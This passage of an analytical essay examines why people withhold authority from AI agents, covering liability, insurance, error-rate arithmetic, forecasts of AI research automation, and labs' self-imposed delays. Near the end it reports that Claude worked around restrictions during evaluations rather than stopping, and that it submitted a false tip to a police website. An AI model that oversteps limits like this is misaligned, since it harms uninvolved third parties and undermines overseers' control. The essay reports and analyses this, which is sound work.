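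A law that simply moved the loss to banks could give them an even stronger reason to block agents. If customers could lose at most $50, they would have much less reason to check an agent's work, and banks would pay for the errors of agents they neither chose nor built. The agent's developer is a better candidate to bear the loss, because it can measure the error rate and reduce it. A developer that pays for mistakes also has a reason not to sell agents with more authority than they can handle.

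In medicine, Doctronic has already obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and the company behind LumineticsCore accepts liability for the system's diagnoses. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability. Clinics that use such a system face less risk from its mistakes, but AI eye tests have still spread slowly, which suggests that liability was not the main obstacle to their adoption.

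Insurers may not want to cover AI agents. In late 2025, several large ones, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. One concern is that the errors won't be independent. Human bookkeepers make different mistakes on different days, but a faulty update could make a million copies of an agent send the wrong payment on the same morning. Even if losses averaged 20 cents a payment, an insurer could do well for years and then fail in a day. It could limit that risk by capping the size of payments, or by covering only agents whose developers release updates to a few customers first.

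New EU rules on defective products will make software developers liable for injuries and property damage, even without proof of negligence. The rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They could help a patient harmed by a faulty medical system, but they don't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose agent empties a bank account would still have to recover the money some other way.

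## What the gap implies for forecasts of AI autonomy

A promise to cover losses might persuade millions of customers to let agents pay their bills, but it would not affect whether an AI company lets agents run its experiments. Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will work by itself partly because they disagree about which of these decisions matters. Some expect that people's reluctance to grant authority will slow AI's effects for decades. Others expect the reluctance to fade as agents improve and competitors adopt them. A third group thinks this reluctance hardly affects the fastest scenarios, in which a few laboratories use AI to build better AI and decide for themselves how closely to supervise it.

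### The case for a lasting brake

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known argument for slow change. It counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so AI could be normal and still have large effects. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then change how they work to use those products. A better model speeds up the first step but does little to speed up the last. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades.

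In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also describes a "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of models don't show whether products are useful. Reliability is one reason. A model that books the right flight 95% of the time would do well on most tests, but the traveller in the first booking example needed 99% before it made sense to stop checking.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They also think companies have commercial reasons to keep that control, because an uncontrolled AI system would make too many expensive mistakes. If they are right, people will keep withholding authority from AI long after they get used to it.

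Businesses appear to be adapting slowly. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That share is rising only gradually, though it is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

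These figures measure use, though, and a firm whose staff ask a chatbot for advice counts the same as one whose AI agents pay its suppliers. A business that doesn't use AI can't have given it authority, so the Census figure puts a rough upper limit of a quarter on the share of businesses that have. The profit figure is harder to interpret. Firms may be seeing little benefit because their staff still approve everything, because the tools aren't good enough, or because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers.

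Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, provide more direct evidence that human review limits the gains. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. Coding agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but output rose by less. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

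Review time can limit how much agents speed up a team. Suppose a team spends 60 hours writing software and 40 hours reviewing it, and agents make the writing eight times as fast. The total falls from 100 hours to 47.5, so the team is only about twice as fast overall. If the agents' code also needs 25% more review, the total is 57.5 hours and the team is 1.7 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the 50 hours of review would limit the team to doubling its speed.

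Some of this slowdown comes from the agents' performance, since reviewers asked for more revisions and were presumably finding things to fix. Better agents would need fewer revisions. Chen and Stratton's result therefore supports the claim that review slows firms down now, but it is weaker evidence that review will still slow them down in ten years.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only "at first". The objection seems logically right, because an AI agent may be able to help a firm reorganise around AI agents, whereas an electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. But an AI agent can't change a banking law or make a customer trust it, and those are the main obstacles to giving AI authority to act.

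### Why the brake might wear off

Most of the reasons for the gap today appear changeable, which supports forecasts that it will close. Participants in the card game handed over more decisions with practice, developers worried less about accuracy as agents improved, and Anthropic changed what millions of approvals looked like by changing one default. These changes all point toward a smaller gap, but they don't show that it will disappear.

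Competition could push firms to give AI much more authority. In the example of the software team, review takes up 40 of the remaining 47.5 hours, so any firm that wants to go faster will try to cut review first. If a rival lets a second AI model check routine changes and keeps people for only 10 hours of review, it finishes in 17.5 hours and works 2.7 times as fast. A firm whose people still read every change would find that speed difficult to match. But the rival may also ship more faults and lose customers, so competing firms will probably hand over authority soonest where faults are easy to fix.

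Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that commercial pressure towards lower standards is real, but argues that companies also copy each other's safety practices to attract staff. Recruitment probably gives researchers at AI companies some influence, but it is less obvious that recruitment would affect a retailer deciding whether its AI purchasing agent needs approval.

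Engineers at AI companies show how much authority people will give AI when they are keen and well informed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that its agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic's engineers are unusual users because they know roughly how often the agents fail, can undo most mistakes, and work for the company that sells the agents.

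### Handing over in steps

If people follow the hand-over rule and agents keep improving, the gap closes for one kind of task at a time. Take a user for whom a check costs $1 and catches half of all errors, and who values control at 50 cents. Rearranging the rule, this user hands over when

e < (c − k) / (d × L) = $0.50 / (0.5 × L) = $1 / L

A task on which an error costs $10 is therefore worth handing over when the agent errs less than 10% of the time, and each tenfold increase in the cost of an error requires a tenfold drop in the error rate. If the error rate halves every six months, a tenfold drop takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings, or about 20 months. The dates below assume that the agent's error rate is 10% in December 2026.

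| Loss from an error | Error rate needed | The user hands over around |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | December 2026 |
| $100 | 1% | August 2028 |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | April 2030 |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | December 2031 |

Even with steady technical progress, this user would take five years to go from letting an agent order lunch to letting it make $10,000 decisions.

The assumed six-month halving may be too slow. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, each doubling halves its error rate on any short task, and each tenfold reduction takes only 13 to 15 months. But the tests used to measure task length usually have a clear right answer. Many of the shopping agents in Visa's trials failed because they didn't ask what the customer wanted, and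 errors of that kind may fall more slowly.

A change in liability shifts the dates. If a developer refunds 90% of any loss, the user's share of a $1,000 error is $100, and the hand-over comes in August 2028 instead of April 2030. But the developer would pay out an average of $9 per task to save the user a check that costs $1, which few companies would keep up. Insurance priced on the true error rate would help people with outdated beliefs more. Someone who last tried an agent 20 months ago, and so thinks it errs ten times as often as it does, could hand over 20 months sooner.

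Liability can also push back the forecast dates. If an agent with a customer's bank password could lose the whole $10,000 balance while making a $100 payment, the customer should treat the payment as a $10,000 task and wait 40 months longer to delegate it than if only the $100 were at risk.

Defaults can override the calculation for people who never change their settings. If a developer turned off approvals by default for $1,000 tasks in August 2028, when the error rate was still 1%, these users would hand over authority 20 months early and lose about $4.50 per task compared with checking (including the 50 cents at which they value control). If the developer never turned approvals off, they would still be approving $10 orders in 2040.

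Removing the user's taste for control completely would bring every date forward by only six months, but raising it from 50 to 90 cents would delay every date by 14 months, and at $1 the user would never hand over anything. Bartling and colleagues found that people value control more as the stakes rise. If that value were 0.1% of the possible loss, it would be 10 cents for a $100 task and $10 for a $10,000 task, where it would exceed the cost of the check however good the agent became. But checking a $10,000 decision properly also takes longer, so the outcome depends on whether the value of control or the cost of checking grows faster.

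The table also assumes that users know the error rate. To be 95% confident that an agent errs less than 0.01% of the time, someone would need to see about 30,000 tasks in a row without an error, because 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05. That would take about eight years for a person who delegates ten tasks a day. Only a company that pools results from many users could establish such a rate sooner, and users would have to believe the company's figure.

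Several other factors could move the dates. Errors may get harder to spot as agents improve, which would make checking less useful and lead users to hand over authority sooner without making the agent safer. Laws may still require human approval, and people who let an agent do a job for years may lose the ability to take it back. The illustration also leaves out losses to other people, which matter a great deal when the user is an AI laboratory.

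### Forecasts in which the public hardly matters

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects much faster change that doesn't depend on shoppers or banks. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, the most aggressive forecaster gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

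Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason for the change was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, close to 2^0.8. Under even their most aggressive model in August, the chance of such a speed by November was less than 4%.

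The forecasters then extended several trends to estimate when a superhuman researcher would arrive. A straight-line continuation of the recent pace of improvement gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in their settings. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. These methods rely on much of the same evidence, and METR's wide range makes the starting point uncertain. If the true acceleration is near 1.3, most of the reason for the new dates disappears.

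If the forecast is roughly right, the public's reluctance has little chance to affect it, because AI companies don't need customers to approve what they do in their own labs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that DeepMind's agents already control a share of its computing budget, and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. DeepMind has not disclosed how large the share is.

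The hand-over rule helps explain why laboratories might grant authority early. A researcher's time is expensive, and a failed experiment mostly wastes computing time. OpenAI has estimated that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), which buys more actions than anyone can read.

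Yet people are still heavily involved. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), but none of the work was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work*, 2026).

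Researchers steer an agent both when they redirect it halfway through and when they refuse to let it continue. Only refusing withholds authority, so DeepMind's 88% is not an approval rate.

Much of the human involvement probably reflects what agents can't yet do, and giving current agents complete freedom would not fully automate a laboratory. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. Udinmwen also reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the company's models.

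A few large decisions, however, may stay with people even when an agent gives good advice on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Even if an agent is quite good at recommending whether to scale up a training run, OpenAI would have reasons to keep that choice.

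DeepMind's own accounts of its progress are hard to reconcile. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress. Only weeks earlier, the safety report had found no significant acceleration. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design and debug its successors, which is much less than AI building them alone. AI could be important to DeepMind's work in this way while the overall pace stays on its earlier trend, perhaps because each further improvement is harder to find.

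Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate on 27 November, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Erdil's 20% covers a period a year longer than the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65%, so they disagree by more than the percentages suggest. But 20% is still high for a sceptic in the debate, and it allows for the possibility that laboratories will move much faster than the rest of the economy.

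### Where permission enters the forecasts

Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do or how useful it will be. They differ in where they account for permission to act, if they include it at all.

| Forecast | What counts as reaching it | Where permission enters |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion | People and organisations change how they work | As one of many things that have to change, with no separate estimate |
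| AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | In the assumption that nobody deliberately slows down |
| AI Futures Project's AI for all white-collar work | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | In the same assumption; employers don't have to use it |
| Erdil's full automation | AI can do, or actually does, all the work | Only if it means actual use |
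| The hand-over illustration | Errors fall below $1 / L | Explicitly, task by task |

A company could reach the superhuman researcher milestone without letting AI researchers act on their own. The milestone's definition refers to what the company would prefer, but the company only has to think that the AI researchers would be more useful. It could still keep all its staff and approve every experiment. It could also hand over much of its research before reaching the milestone, to agents that are worse than its best people but much cheaper.

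Permission also affects the data used in forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two ways to predict when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. The earlier method used METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete. Those tests measure ability, while speed-up and revenue also depend on what people let the AI do.

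If a laboratory removed its approval prompts without changing the model, its programmers would probably get faster, and a forecaster who extended that trend would mistake the change in supervision for a gain in ability. One of the November methods has the same problem. It extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, which effectively assumes that Anthropic will keep handing over work at the recent rate. That may well happen, but it depends partly on management decisions.

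The AI Futures Project's forecast leaves out the step from being able to do work to being authorized to do it, and that step is larger in the wider economy. The forecast is consistent with a 2028 in which AI could do all white-collar work while Wells Fargo still makes customers responsible for their AI agents' mistakes and most states still require a doctor to renew a prescription.

### Laboratories that held back

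AI companies sometimes withhold authority from their own agents. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

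Anthropic judged the harm to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The decision was more like a regulator's than a shopper's because the possible losses fell on the police and other website owners, who had not agreed to take part in a test. A two-month delay also suggests that checking afterwards would not have protected them.

In November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. If six more generations of Claude separate us from a dangerous level of capability, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days.

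The delay could be much shorter still, because research continues with the older model. Suppose that model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 1.7 times as fast. In 14 days with the older model, Anthropic does work that would have taken 12.4 days with the new one, so it loses 1.6 days. Amodei also wants a law that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. At the same speeds, a 90-day wait would delay research by less than 11 days. The delay would be longer if the new model were a bigger improvement, which is also when a wait would be most useful.

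Anthropic has delayed a training run, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay will last at least six weeks, but smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

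These measures show that laboratories can withhold authority quickly when they want to, but they are voluntary, and Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as an experiment. A laboratory that supervises its agents more closely slows only itself down, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to everyone else. Amodei proposes legislation that binds every frontier company, without a general pause. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.
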